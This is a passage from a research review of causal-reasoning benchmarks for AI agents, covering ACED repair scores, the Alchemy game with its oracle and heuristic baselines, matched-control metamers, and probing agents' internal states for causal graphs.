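| Confounded chain | A signal that shares a confounder with the outcome looks like its cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
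| Selection | The records leave out some units, which distorts the correlations | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Instrument only | Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| Surrogate trap | One control changes the reported outcome but not the true objective | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | Both too little and too much of a control fail | 37 | 72 | 61 |
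| Competing causes | Two independent problems need separate fixes | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Across the 12 models tested, the share of systems in which both the fix and the account passed ranged from 0% to 43%, with GPT-6 Astra highest. GPT-6.1 Sol followed with 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 17%. Opus's figure comes from all 540 test systems, while those for the GPT-6 models are averages of three runs on 54 of them. Single runs are unreliable, and Sol's three gave 43%, 22% and 31%.

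A short script fixed 51% of the 54 systems, nearly as many as the best model, Astra, which fixed 53%. The script ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the right dose of the best one or two. On all 540 systems, it fixed 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Opus and 8.3% for a script that chose controls and doses at random.

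The script tested its guesses by intervening, so it did not rely on correlations alone, but it built no causal model. It fixed no systems with competing causes or hidden subtypes, and it explained the mechanism poorly. A fix rate of about 50% is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands the system. Fixing systems with competing causes or hidden subtypes would be stronger evidence, but the models also failed on almost all of those.

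### Where the repairs went wrong

Chen and colleagues could simulate every intervention an agent tried as if it were the final recommendation. They used this to record how far each agent got in its first run on the 54 systems. The figures are percentages of systems:

| Model | Tested an effective control on its own | Also in the right direction | Tried a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
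|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The GPT-6 models usually found an effective control but often missed the right dose or a second control. Opus more often failed to test an effective control in the helpful direction. Once any agent had tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time. Sol also recommended a working fix in at least three systems where it had never tried one. It must have extrapolated from its other experiments or guessed. Examining such cases more closely could show whether it had combined what it knew about separate controls.

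The second part of the benchmark asks explicit causal questions, such as which variables affect a target or which treatment helps without harming a protected group. Agents can request data but have only four turns. With a design that separates planning, analysis and interpretation, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90% of the main questions correctly, although it almost never repaired a system. With the same design, the GPT-6 models repaired systems more often but answered fewer of the questions correctly (41% for Astra and 47% for Sol).

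The contrast is partly due to the agent design. With a simpler design that combined reasoning and code, Astra and Sol both scored 77%, close to Gemini's 79%. The GPT-6 models' low scores therefore do not show that they can't answer causal questions, but Gemini's success at answering them did not lead to success at repair. Answering a question about a named treatment is easier than deciding which of 25 controls to test.

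Agents also failed some repairs because they lost track of evidence. In the standard setting, they saw only the latest result and their own notes, though they could reopen earlier data with code. When Chen and colleagues gave them the full conversation instead, the rate of fully accepted repairs rose from 41% to 56% for Astra and from 4% to 19% for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

### Whether an agent acts on the graph it reports

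An agent may report one causal model and use something else to act. In *CausaLab*, GPT-5.2-high predicted 98% to 100% of frequencies correctly in four-variable systems when it could intervene but had no earlier measurements. Yet the causal models it reported scored an F1 of only 0.24 to 0.33 for the arrows into the frequency. An agent that relied on such poor models probably could not predict nearly every frequency.

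With three interventions, the published averages were 0.31 for precision, 0.33 for recall, 0.32 for F1 on all arrows and 0.34 for F1 on the coefficients. Scores this similar would result if about a third of the final reports were nearly perfect and the rest were blank or unreadable to the scoring software. In that case, the agent might have known the equation but failed to record it properly. The averages cannot confirm this explanation, which is original to this report, but anyone with the logs could check it.

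Studies of other tasks also find a gap between what language models represent and what they do. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models in strategic games often fail to choose the best action given their own beliefs, whether researchers decode those beliefs from the model's internals or the model states them. Including the beliefs in the prompt did not consistently improve play. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that models in text-based grid worlds often represented relevant information more reliably than they acted on it. These studies concern beliefs about opponents and locations, so they do not show how common such gaps are for causal graphs.

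Researchers can check a reported graph by using it to predict the agent's next choice. The earlier quiz that sets two variables at once would work for this, because the chain A→B→C favours the unconnected variable D, while adding up rows of an effect table favours C. If an agent reports the chain but repeatedly picks C, it is probably not using the graph it reported. If its choices matched the graph on many such quizzes, especially where an effect table would favour the other option, that would be good evidence that the report reflects the model the agent acts on.

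A fix can also be right when the account is wrong. In *ACED*, only 55% of working fixes came with an acceptable account. A grower who only wants to restore a greenhouse's yield may not care that the agent named the wrong signal as a marker. A wrong account matters when someone uses it to decide what to measure or to predict what will happen after the system changes. It would therefore be a mistake to add the scores for fixes and accounts together, because they measure different things.

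### Agents that cannot write a report

Agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning usually can't describe a graph in words, but researchers can let them report it in other ways. Sauter and colleagues' agent, for example, could edit the arrows in a graph, and it learned to do so because its training reward depended on the final graph. This shows that a network can learn to produce graphs, but not that a network trained only on quizzes would infer one. Adding a graph reward to the five-variable task would change the agent being trained, so its graphs might not explain the original agent's score.

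Zhang and colleagues avoid this by freezing an agent after training and asking it a fixed set of questions about what it has retained, such as which variable an action directly changes and after what delay. In one family of noisy systems with hidden conditions, a learner trained on reward scored an F1 of 0.33 for the direct targets of its actions. In a related comparison, a model trained to predict observations got 90.5% of its next-step predictions right but scored only 0.24 on direct targets. The researchers' own method, which stores a separate record for each mechanism, reached 0.79. They designed both the questions and the method, so the comparison favours their method, but the other learners' low scores still show that a model can predict well without keeping an accessible record of the mechanism.

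They also tested TD-MPC2, a published agent with a learned model of simulated robot bodies. A decoder trained on the frozen model's internal state correctly predicted the direction of an action's effect 92% of the time. When the researchers reversed one actuator (the part that turns a command into movement), accuracy for that actuator fell to 6% because the model still encoded the old direction. Testing each actuator in five states was enough to find the reversed one, and correcting only that actuator raised accuracy to 95%.

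The ways a benchmark can be too easy also apply to trained agents. A network rewarded for predicting crystal frequencies would still need only one equation, and a trained agent could learn to test controls in order of correlation, as the *ACED* script does. Researchers can also trace which interventions an agent tries without asking it to explain them. Dasgupta and colleagues could have done this to see whether their agents' interventions varied with earlier results.

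The causes of failure are less likely to carry over from language models to reinforcement-learning agents. The language models had no training on these benchmarks, and some stopped early or lost track of their evidence. A reinforcement-learning agent would tend to learn to use its remaining experiments if they increased its reward. After millions of episodes, it could also exploit regularities of the generator that a language model new to the task would not know. Language models have learned about causal graphs from text and can try to draw one when asked, even if the task doesn't require it. A network trained only on quiz rewards has not had that training and may never have represented the graph at all.

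## Comparing agents with optimal, random and matched-control baselines

In the first tests of *Alchemy*, the video game with a new hidden causal system in every episode, the best learning agent averaged 156 points. That score alone doesn't show whether the agent learned anything about those systems, so the game's designers at DeepMind also scored three reference agents: one that knew the hidden system, one that inferred it from experience, and one that ignored it.

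### Stones, potions and a cube

An episode has ten trials, and in each trial the player gets three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone into a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour, shape or value. A stone is always worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points, which the player earns by dropping it into a cauldron. The hidden rules, called a chemistry, stay the same for all ten trials, so a player can learn what the potions do and then use that knowledge to make valuable stones.

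Only eight kinds of stone can occur in an episode, one for each corner of a cube. Each corner has three coordinates, each either −1 or 1. A stone's value is the sum of its coordinates, except that (1, 1, 1) is worth 15 instead of 3. A potion moves a stone along an edge of the cube by changing one coordinate in one direction. If a green potion changes the first coordinate from −1 to 1, it turns a stone at (−1, 1, 1), worth 1 point, into one worth 15, but does nothing to a stone whose first coordinate is already 1.

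Some rules hold in every chemistry. Potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise. All potions of one colour work along parallel edges. Some edges may be missing, in which case a potion works on fewer stones, but the missing edges also follow a pattern. The software varies which edges exist (109 arrangements), which pair belongs to which direction of the cube (6), which way each potion in a pair moves a stone (8), and what the stones at each corner look like (8 × 4). Multiplying these gives 167,424 possible chemistries.

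The cube isn't a causal graph in the sense used so far, although its designers call it one, because its corners are states of a stone rather than variables, and a pair of potions can move a stone back and forth along the same edge. A player can still learn the potions' effects at different levels of generality. A table of effects would need 48 entries, one for each combination of eight stones and six potions. A player who knows the rules, and knows that no edges are missing, can work out all 48 after seeing one potion from each of the three pairs change a stone, because the same change applies along all parallel edges and the other potion in the pair reverses it (an original calculation).

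### What 156 points are worth

The first reference agent, the oracle, receives the full chemistry and searches for the best actions. The ideal observer has to infer the chemistry by tracking every chemistry that fits what it has seen. It considers all possible actions and outcomes, but only up to the end of the current trial. Planning over all ten trials would take too much computation, so the ideal observer may fall slightly short of the true optimum. The random heuristic dips random stones into random potions. It cashes in any stone that reaches 15 points and, once the potions run out, any other stone with a positive value.

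The designers trained two kinds of agent, named after their training methods. The V-MPO agent used a transformer and the IMPALA agent an LSTM. These are the average scores over 1,000 test episodes, with percentages that this report has added:

| Player | Score | Distance covered from random heuristic to ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 | 103% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 100% |
| V-MPO, 3D game | 156.2 | 8% |
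| V-MPO, symbolic game | 155.4 | 7% |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 0% |
| IMPALA, 3D game | 140.2 | −4% |

The best agent earned 55% of the ideal observer's score, but the random heuristic earned 51%. The agent's improvement over the heuristic was about 8% of the ideal observer's improvement over it, or (156.2 − 145.7) / (284.4 − 145.7).

The percentage depends on which lower reference agent is used. The random heuristic does quite well without any information about the particular system, much as random graphs score surprisingly well in the Active Causal Discovery Benchmark. It does use the facts that 15 is the highest value and that negative stones lose points. The agents would have looked much better in comparison with a player that chose every action at random.

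V-MPO's lead of 10.5 points over the heuristic is almost five standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. But an agent could gain a few points without learning any chemistry, for example by always working on the most valuable unfinished stone, which usually needs the fewest changes to reach 15.

The game is also a limited test of experimentation, because the score depends mostly on whether an agent uses the chemistry and very little on how efficiently the agent discovers it. The ideal observer scored only 4 points less than the oracle, so a good player loses almost no points by having to discover the chemistry. A player that scored no better than the random heuristic in the first trial but played the other nine like the oracle would earn about 274 points, or 93% of the distance.

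### Why the agents scored so low

An agent could fail at a 3D game because it can't interpret the picture or control its movements. In the symbolic version, the agent receives a list of the stones and potions and chooses which stone to put where. V-MPO scored no better in this version, even after a billion training episodes, so those difficulties can't explain its low score. Unfamiliar chemistries can't explain it either, because V-MPO trained on each chemistry for an average of about 6,000 episodes.

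The designers also compared how many potions each agent used. The ideal observer used fewer in the last trial than in the first, because by then it knew which ones would help. V-MPO used more than the ideal observer in the first trial and did not cut down later. Even an agent that only recorded each potion's effects should waste fewer potions as its record grows, so V-MPO apparently did not keep such a record. However, constant potion use can also mean that an agent has nothing left to learn. An agent given the full chemistry as an extra input also used about as many potions at the end as at the start.

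To check whether the agent had seen enough to work out the chemistry, the designers calculated the posterior entropy, which here is the logarithm of the number of possible chemistries that still fit everything the agent has seen. V-MPO's actions narrowed these down effectively, so the agent had the evidence and failed to use it. The narrowing is not a sign of deliberate experimentation, because a player who dips stones into potions at random also sees what the potions do.

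Another analysis tested for knowledge that potions come in opposite pairs. The designers wrote two programs that played by looking one step ahead and estimating from earlier results what each potion would do. One had the pairing built in, so it could predict the green potion's effect after seeing the red potion's. The designers then calculated which program better predicted each agent's choices. The program with the pairing built in better predicted the choices of the ideal observer, and the other better predicted those of V-MPO and the random heuristic.

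V-MPO's match with a player that learns each potion's effect separately is evidence that V-MPO did not use the pairs, but not that it learned the effects one by one. The analysis also matched the random heuristic with that player, even though the heuristic makes no predictions.

The designers next gave the agent some of the knowledge it seemed to lack. With the true chemistry as an extra input, the symbolic agent scored almost as well as the ideal observer. With the ideal observer's list of chemistries that were still possible, it scored a little lower but far above its original level. It also used fewer potions in later trials, and its choices were now consistent with those of the player that knew about the pairs. The agent could therefore act on knowledge of the chemistry but had not learned to infer it. In the 3D game, the extra inputs helped much less until the agent also received the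 symbolic list of stones and potions, so there it also had trouble connecting the chemistry with what it saw.

The most surprising improvement came from an auxiliary task, an extra training goal besides earning reward. The agent had to report how many stones of each size, colour, shape and value were present and how many potions of each colour. In the symbolic game, this information was already in its input, yet the task brought its score close to the ideal observer's without any additional information during the test. Its potion use and the remaining uncertainty now fell over the trials. Predicting the chemistry itself helped less, which the designers suggest may be because it is about as hard as playing well.

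Prediction tasks may help by improving what a network stores about its situation. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) found that, in other tasks, agents with separate prediction modules had internal states closer to optimal Bayesian beliefs than standard meta-trained agents did.

A strategy that ignored the hidden structure thus scored more than half the optimum. But the low score also didn't show that such a network can't learn the chemistry, since it did learn it when given a different training signal. If an agent trained only on reward fails a causal benchmark, the cause may be its training rather than its capacity.

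### Predicting the effect of an untried potion

A plain effect table probably can't achieve a near-ideal score. With twelve potions per trial, a player needs at least four trials to try all 48 combinations, although a partly filled table would already help. A more direct test is to ask about a potion the player has never tried, for which the table has no entry.

Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, ran such a test on a small transformer. They used only chemistries without missing edges and held out about a tenth of these from training. The network saw every effect of two potion pairs and had to predict what a potion from the third pair would do to a given stone. Without the third pair, the cube splits into two squares of four stones each, and the network has to work out which stone in one square connects to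 which stone in the other. In the runs that Saha and colleagues analysed, it learned to do this for new chemistries, which it could not have done by looking up past results.

The network did rely on another regularity. Neighbouring corners of the cube always have neighbouring values, so a stone worth 15 is next to stones worth 1. During training, the network learned to use the values to pick out neighbours before it learned to find the right square. When Saha and colleagues hid all the values from the trained network, its accuracy fell below 10%, worse than guessing among the eight stones. Accuracy could still exceed 40% when they hid only the value of the stone in the question. The network had never trained with hidden values, so the unfamiliar input may explain some of the drop. The regularity holds in every chemistry, and an ideal learner would use it too, but it would mislead a network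 in a game that assigned the values differently.

Saha and colleagues also varied the length of the potion sequences. Given the effect of each individual potion, the network learned to predict the results of sequences of two, three, four or five potions at about the same point in training. A player with a complete effect table could make these predictions by looking up each step in turn. The reverse task, working out the effects of individual potions from the results of sequences, took longer to learn for longer sequences. In both tasks, the network learned from correct answers and did not choose its own experiments, so these results do not show what a reward-trained agent would learn.

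### One learned model, six different scores

Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023), in *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, separated learning the game from deciding what to do. They recorded a million episodes of random play in the symbolic game and trained a transformer to predict each next observation and reward from everything earlier in the episode. A search algorithm then used this network to simulate possible futures and choose an action. The following scores all come from the same network, with different amounts of search (the percentages are again original):

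| Simulated positions explored | Score | Distance covered from random heuristic to ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 | −48% |
| 500 | 161.8 | 12% |
| 1,250 | 207.1 | 44% |
| 2,500 | 220.5 | 54% |
| 5,000 | 229.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 251.5 | 76% |

With the most search, the system covered about ten times as much of the distance as V-MPO, although it learned from a thousandth as many episodes. With the least search, it scored far below the random heuristic. Its knowledge of the game was the same both times, so an agent with a good world model can still score low if it plans poorly.

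Pinon and colleagues did not test what the network had learned about the chemistry. The network must use earlier results from the episode to predict a potion's effect, but it could do so with an effect table, the rules of the cube or some mixture of the two. It is also unclear why the best version scored no higher than 76%. If the same search algorithm did better with the ideal observer's exact beliefs in place of the network, errors in the network would explain at least part of the shortfall.

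An agent's *Alchemy* score also depends on both the quality of its experiments and how well it uses the results. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) separates the two by letting an agent collect observations and then measuring how well a predictor can use them to forecast other transitions in the same chemistry. Without noise, the predictor can be an exact Bayesian learner, so if its forecasts are poor, the agent must have chosen uninformative experiments. Rewarding agents for finding surprising outcomes was unreliable in noisy environments, where an outcome can be surprising without being informative.

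### Language models at the cauldron

Sawyer and colleagues turned the symbolic game into text and tested language models without training them on it. They report each score as a fraction of the oracle's. The random heuristic's original score is about 0.5 on this scale, so a model could score 0.5 without having learned anything.

Without any help, Gemini 2.5 clearly beat the heuristic and o4-mini beat it by less, while Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o did not beat it significantly. None of the four improved significantly between the first trial and the last five. In Gemini's case this was because it already did well in the first trial, whereas the others started low and stayed there. As with potion use, the lack of a trend can mean either that an agent learned rapidly or that it did not learn at all.

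Telling the models about the potion pairs, the highest and lowest values and the consistency of the effects greatly raised every model's score except Gemini's, which rose only slightly. Asking the models to summarise what they had seen after each trial also helped, and all except o4-mini then improved significantly over the episode. The summaries added no new information, so the low unaided scores of Claude and GPT-4o were not due to a lack of evidence or an inability to use it. When Claude received the rules in advance, it dropped stones with negative values into the cauldron in 20% to 25% of trials, a mistake that had little to do with the chemistry and that the random heuristic never makes.

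In another experiment, the chemistry changed without warning after ten trials. The models could write summaries and had some of the rules. Scores for Gemini and Claude fell and then recovered, while GPT-4o, which had been doing well, dropped to the level of the heuristic and stayed there. The change would not have affected a player that ignored the chemistry, so these models must have been relying on what they had learned about the old one. Sawyer and colleagues do not use the initial drop as evidence of this.

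Each condition had only ten episodes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do much better. Comparing newer models with the heuristic would still be useful, because it would show how much of a higher score comes from learning the chemistry.

### Boards with the same statistics but no rule

Comparing an agent with an ideal observer and a random heuristic shows how far it is from the best possible score, but an agent can close much of the gap between random and optimal scores by using statistical patterns, without learning the rule behind them. A matched control task can test for this by keeping the patterns and removing the rule. An agent that relies on the patterns should do equally well on both tasks.

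Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, built such controls for a game on a 7×7 grid. All tiles start white except one red tile, and clicking a white tile reveals whether it is red or blue. The player has to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On the rule-based boards, the red tiles follow one of eight rules. For example, they may form a symmetrical pattern, a rectangle, a pattern containing two copies of the same shape, or one that branches like a tree.

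To make the controls, Kumar and colleagues trained a network for each rule to predict a hidden tile from the other 48. The networks were typically 95% to 99% accurate. Starting from a random board, the researchers hid one tile and recoloured it red with the probability the network gave. They went through all 49 tiles this way 20 times. This procedure, called Gibbs sampling, produces boards that look much like the originals but often break the rule. The researchers call these boards task metamers, after metamers in colour vision, which look identical but consist of different mixtures of light.

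The two kinds of board had similar numbers of red tiles, neighbouring tiles with matching colours, and matching groups of three. The differences were not statistically significant, except for some under the pyramid and symmetry rules.

The researchers trained separate recurrent agents on each kind of board and tested them on new ones. They also recruited 800 people, who each played one kind of board without training. Their scoring used a reference agent that clicks at random next to red tiles it has already found. If it uncovered an average of 12 blue tiles on a board with a standard deviation of 3, for example, a player who uncovered 6 would be two standard deviations better. This adjusts for the difficulty of each board. In the results below, t is the size of the difference in standard errors:

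| Comparison | Who or what did better | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans on rule-based boards and metamers | Rule-based boards | 13.8 | < 0.001 |
| Agents on rule-based boards and metamers | Metamers | 4.9 | < 0.001 |
| Humans and agents on rule-based boards | Humans | 13.2 | < 0.001 |
| Humans and agents on metamers | Agents, slightly | 0.95 | 0.34 |

Humans and agents showed opposite patterns, and the interaction between player type and board type was very strong (F = 889, p < 0.001). Kumar and colleagues also write that agents significantly outperformed humans on metamers. This is true for seven of the eight rules taken separately, but not for all eight together.

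Other exceptions were that agents did better with the rule than without it for rectangles and crosses, and that symmetry did not significantly help humans. Three other types of network, including a transformer, also did better on metamers overall.

Individual choices suggest how the agents played. On one half-finished symmetrical board, the agent favoured a tile that had to be blue by symmetry, while most people chose one that had to be red. Like the potion-pair analysis, this comparison tests for a specific piece of knowledge instead of inferring it from the total score.

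### How much the metamers show

The tasks are not causal, because clicking a tile reveals its colour but changes nothing else on the board. The agents' difficulties with rectangles or trees therefore may not extend to causal graphs. People also had a lifetime's experience of symmetrical and rectangular objects, whereas the agents had only their training boards, so the human advantage may reflect familiarity with these rules more than a general ability to find rules.

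Two further criticisms are this report's own. The metamers contain whatever regularities one small network learned, so they may be especially easy for other networks to learn. They may also be more or less predictable than the rule-based boards in ways that counts of pairs and triples do not capture. An ideal Bayesian player for each kind of board would show how much an agent could gain from the rule, but Kumar and colleagues had only a lower reference agent.

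### A matched control for causal graphs

The same idea could apply to a causal benchmark such as the five-variable task. This report proposes the following design, which assumes that the software shuffles the variables' numbering in every episode.

In an ordinary episode, all rows of the effect table come from one causal system. In a control episode, the software would draw a separate system for each variable and use it only when the agent or the quiz sets that variable. Any single experiment, including its noise, would then look like one from an ordinary episode, but the experiments would not fit together. A table for three variables might look like this:

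| Intervention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(A=1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| do(B=1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(C=1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is possible by itself, but together they imply that A affects B, B affects C and C affects A, which no causal graph without cycles can produce. The software would keep only tables with such a contradiction. This favours rows with many effects, so designers would also have to choose ordinary systems with similar numbers of effects and, like Kumar and colleagues, check that other statistics match.

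An agent with an effect table should do equally well in both kinds of episode if it may set every variable before the quiz, since the answer is always in one row of the table. Equal scores would confirm that the control is not harder in some irrelevant way. An agent that tried to fit all its results to one graph might do worse in the control episodes.

The more informative test allows one fewer experiment. Suppose there are three variables, with weights of −1, 0 or 1 as before. The agent sets A to 5 and sees B at about 5 and C at about −5. It then sets C, and neither A nor B changes. The quiz sets B to −5, an intervention the agent has not tried.

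In an ordinary episode, ignoring the adjustment for the number of effects, three equally likely combinations of causal order and weights fit these results. In two of them, A affects C directly and B has no effect on C. In the third, A affects C only through B, and setting B to −5 raises C to 5. C therefore averages 5/3, or about 1.7, while A stays near 0. An agent that can reason this way picks C and earns about 1.7 on average, whereas an agent with only an effect table has to guess between A and C.

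In a control episode, B's row comes from a different system. Positive and negative effects are equally likely regardless of the other experiments' results, so no agent can average more than 0 on this quiz. The difference between an agent's ordinary and control scores would measure how much it gains from combining its experiments. Dividing this difference by that of an ideal Bayesian learner would give a plain effect table 0% and the ideal learner 100%.

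As with the two-variable quiz, a high percentage could also come from a narrower rule, such as "when A raises B and lowers C, B is more likely to lower C than to raise it." Designers could check for such rules by using larger systems in which the agent has to combine several experiments.

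## Looking for a causal model inside the agent

An agent's quiz answers don't show how it worked them out. In the five-variable task, an agent that stores a table of effects would make the same choices as one that stores a causal graph. Harder quizzes and control episodes exclude some of the rules the agent might be using, but other rules will always fit its answers.

Researchers can also examine the agent's network. They can record the activity of every unit, replay an episode exactly, and change part of the network's memory to see whether the agent's choice changes.

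### Why training favours Bayesian behaviour

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why meta-training should push an agent towards Bayesian inference. In one of their examples, a network has to give the probability of heads before each toss of a simulated coin, whose bias is redrawn every episode. The network never sees the bias, and the training loss compares its predictions only with the tosses.

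To minimize its average loss, the network has to average the chance of heads over all possible coins, giving more weight to coins that fit the tosses so far. This follows Bayes' rule, although nobody programmed it in. If all biases are equally common in training, the best estimate of the chance of heads after two heads and one tail is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%. The network only needs to store the counts, so heads-tails and tails-heads can lead to the same internal state. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on this task, and a plot of its states closely resembled the theoretical grid of counts.

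In a causal benchmark, the hidden causal system takes the place of the coin. An agent with the highest possible average reward would choose its experiments and answers as if it updated the probability of every possible system after each reading. Such an agent is called Bayes-optimal, and the probabilities are called its belief. Ortega and colleagues say "as if" because the network need not calculate these probabilities explicitly. They also say that it is a very strong assumption that training finds the best solution.

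Even a Bayes-optimal agent may not store the whole graph. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) points out that in many tasks an agent can act optimally without the full belief. In the five-variable task, for example, an agent could earn the full average reward by knowing which of 18 combinations of best answers applied.

The optimality is also relative to the training distribution. The five-variable generator apparently never draws an arrow from a higher-numbered variable to a lower-numbered one. A Bayes-optimal agent for that generator would give such an arrow a probability of zero, and no experiment could raise it. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Bayes-optimal agents treat the uncertainty in new situations as known, and do not act differently when they lack knowledge.

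Real networks can do better than a strict Bayesian learner outside their training distribution. The agent of Lampinen and colleagues coped with a strong effect of D on E that had never occurred in training. A strict Bayesian learner with the training distribution as its prior would have ruled that effect out. The theory does not predict this success. Ortega and colleagues note that a network's behaviour on inputs and memory states that did not occur in training depends on how well it generalises.

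### Translating network states into Bayesian beliefs

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, such as coin tossing, and four were slot machines with two levers. The researchers trained ten LSTM networks per task. The networks' predictions and rewards were almost identical to those of Bayes-optimal learners.

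Mikulik and colleagues compared the inner workings of a network and a Bayesian learner using the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if a fixed translation turns every state of N into a state of M that produces the same output and leads to the corresponding next state. They gave the network and the Bayesian learner the same inputs, trained a second small network to translate between their states, and checked the translation on 500 new episodes.

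When Mikulik and colleagues translated the LSTM's states into Bayesian ones, the Bayesian learner produced nearly the same outputs as the LSTM. The opposite translation was less accurate on some tasks. They suspect this is because the LSTMs retain unnecessary detail. The Bayesian learner is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but an LSTM may be in a different state after each, and a translation can't produce two states from one. Another possible reason (this report's suggestion, not theirs) is that they translated only two to four components of the LSTM's state and set the rest to their averages. This may have removed information the LSTM needed.

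In the slot-machine tasks, the translator could also recover Bayesian states from the untrained networks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect, in which an untrained recurrent network scrambles its inputs but keeps most of the information in them. A translator can therefore recover wins and losses from a network that has never learned to use them.

None of the 14 tasks involved a causal graph. For a slot machine with independent levers, the Bayes-optimal learner needs only the number of wins and losses for each lever, which amounts to an effect table. So a network's agreement with that learner doesn't show that the network would work out a graph if a task required one.

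Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, also argue that an agent's recurrent state acts as a belief about its current task, but they tested this through behaviour. They compared an ordinary meta-trained agent with one whose memory they erased between rounds, but which learned after the first round which task it was in. In one environment, one of two levers always gave a reward and the other never did. Both agents guessed on the first pull and chose correctly on the other nine, for an average total reward of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. The agents also behaved alike in a corridor with a goal at one end.

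This is weak evidence that the agent has a belief in any rich sense. There are only two possible tasks, so one pull reveals the current one, and the agent has to remember a single bit. An agent that repeated a lever if it gave a reward and switched otherwise would also earn 9.5. Alver and Precup attribute the poor *Alchemy* scores to the game's complexity, but the auxiliary task described earlier raised an agent's score without making the game simpler.

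### Heuristics and rare graphs

A limited network may be unable to represent the Bayesian solution. When Mikulik and colleagues used networks that received only the last few steps as input, performance fell sharply.

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, argue that such limits can produce heuristics that ignore some information. They meta-trained models with limited computational resources to choose between two options, as when someone compares films by rating, director and awards. A model given the ranking of the attributes by importance learned to choose using only the most important one. A model given only the information that every attribute counted in an option's favour learned to weight them equally. Without either kind of information, the model learned a separate weight for each attribute. In three experiments, the vast majority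 of human participants also used a heuristic when it was the best strategy for someone with limited resources.

A related proposal in psychology is that people learn a quick approximation to Bayesian inference that is as accurate as possible on average over the questions they usually face. They may therefore learn to ignore information that rarely matters, even in the unusual cases when it does matter.

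For causal benchmarks, the Bayesian and heuristic accounts differ most clearly on rare graphs. Suppose the chain A→B→C→D occurs in one training episode in 1,000, and an agent with a faulty rule loses 5 points each time. The average loss is only 0.005 points per episode, so training does little to correct the rule in a limited network. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with odds of 999 to 1 against the chain, but the evidence from a clear experiment easily outweighs them. With the noise used in the five-variable task, a shift of 5 is more than ten times the standard deviation of a reading.

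The Bayes-optimal agent should therefore do about as well on the chain as on common graphs when its experiments are decisive. If the results fit both the chain and a common graph, it should choose the common one, just as a heuristic might. An average over all rare graphs would mix these two cases. This example is original to this report, but any benchmark with a known generator could include this test.

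### Decoding a graph

Researchers can look for a graph inside an agent by recording its memory just before the quiz and training a probe, a small separate model, to predict the true arrows from that memory. They should then test the probe on new graphs. But a powerful probe could work out the arrows itself from an effect table in the agent's memory.

A linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, reduces this problem. Suppose three variables always come in the causal order A, B, C. The direct weight from A to C is

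T(A→C) − T(A→B) × T(B→C),

and a linear probe can't do the multiplication. If each weight is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the best linear probe of a noise-free effect table explains 60% of the variance in this direct weight (an original calculation). A linear probe of the agent's memory would have to do clearly better to suggest that the agent had removed the indirect effect.

It should also do better on the trained agent than on an untrained network of the same design, because even random connections can multiply some of their inputs.

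A network can also contain a clear picture of a graph without relying on it fully. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) gave a language model a random walk between neighbouring words on a 4×4 grid. The model learned to predict valid next words, and a plot of its internal activity came to resemble the grid. Moving a word's activity within this plot had some effect on the predictions, but the plotted activity did not fully explain them.

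*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026, ICLR Blogposts) offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the model can predict "bird" when "apple" appears again. Like an effect table, this lookup needs a record of what followed what but no map. When Arditi switched off the 32 components most involved in the lookup, accuracy fell from about 90% to 40%, but the grid remained in the plot. Switching off 32 random components lowered accuracy only to about 85%. Arditi also produced a grid by giving each word a random vector and then adding the average of its neighbours' vectors. Other components of the model do something similar when they copy information from the preceding word.

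### Editing the graph

Researchers can test whether an agent uses the decoded graph by changing it. Take a chain A→B→C with both weights equal to 1, and an unconnected variable D. Before the quiz, the researchers edit the agent's memory so that the probe reads a weight of −1 from B to C. The best choices would then be these:

| Quiz | Before the edit | After, with a graph | After, with an effect table |
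|---|---|---|---|
| B set to −5 | A or D | C | C |
| A set to −5 | D | C | D |
| D set to −5 | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C |

If the agent uses a graph, the edit should also reverse A's effect on C, because that effect passes through B. If it uses an effect table, the edit changes one entry and leaves A's row unchanged. The quiz on B confirms that the edit took effect, and the quiz on D can reveal broader damage. This design is original to this report.

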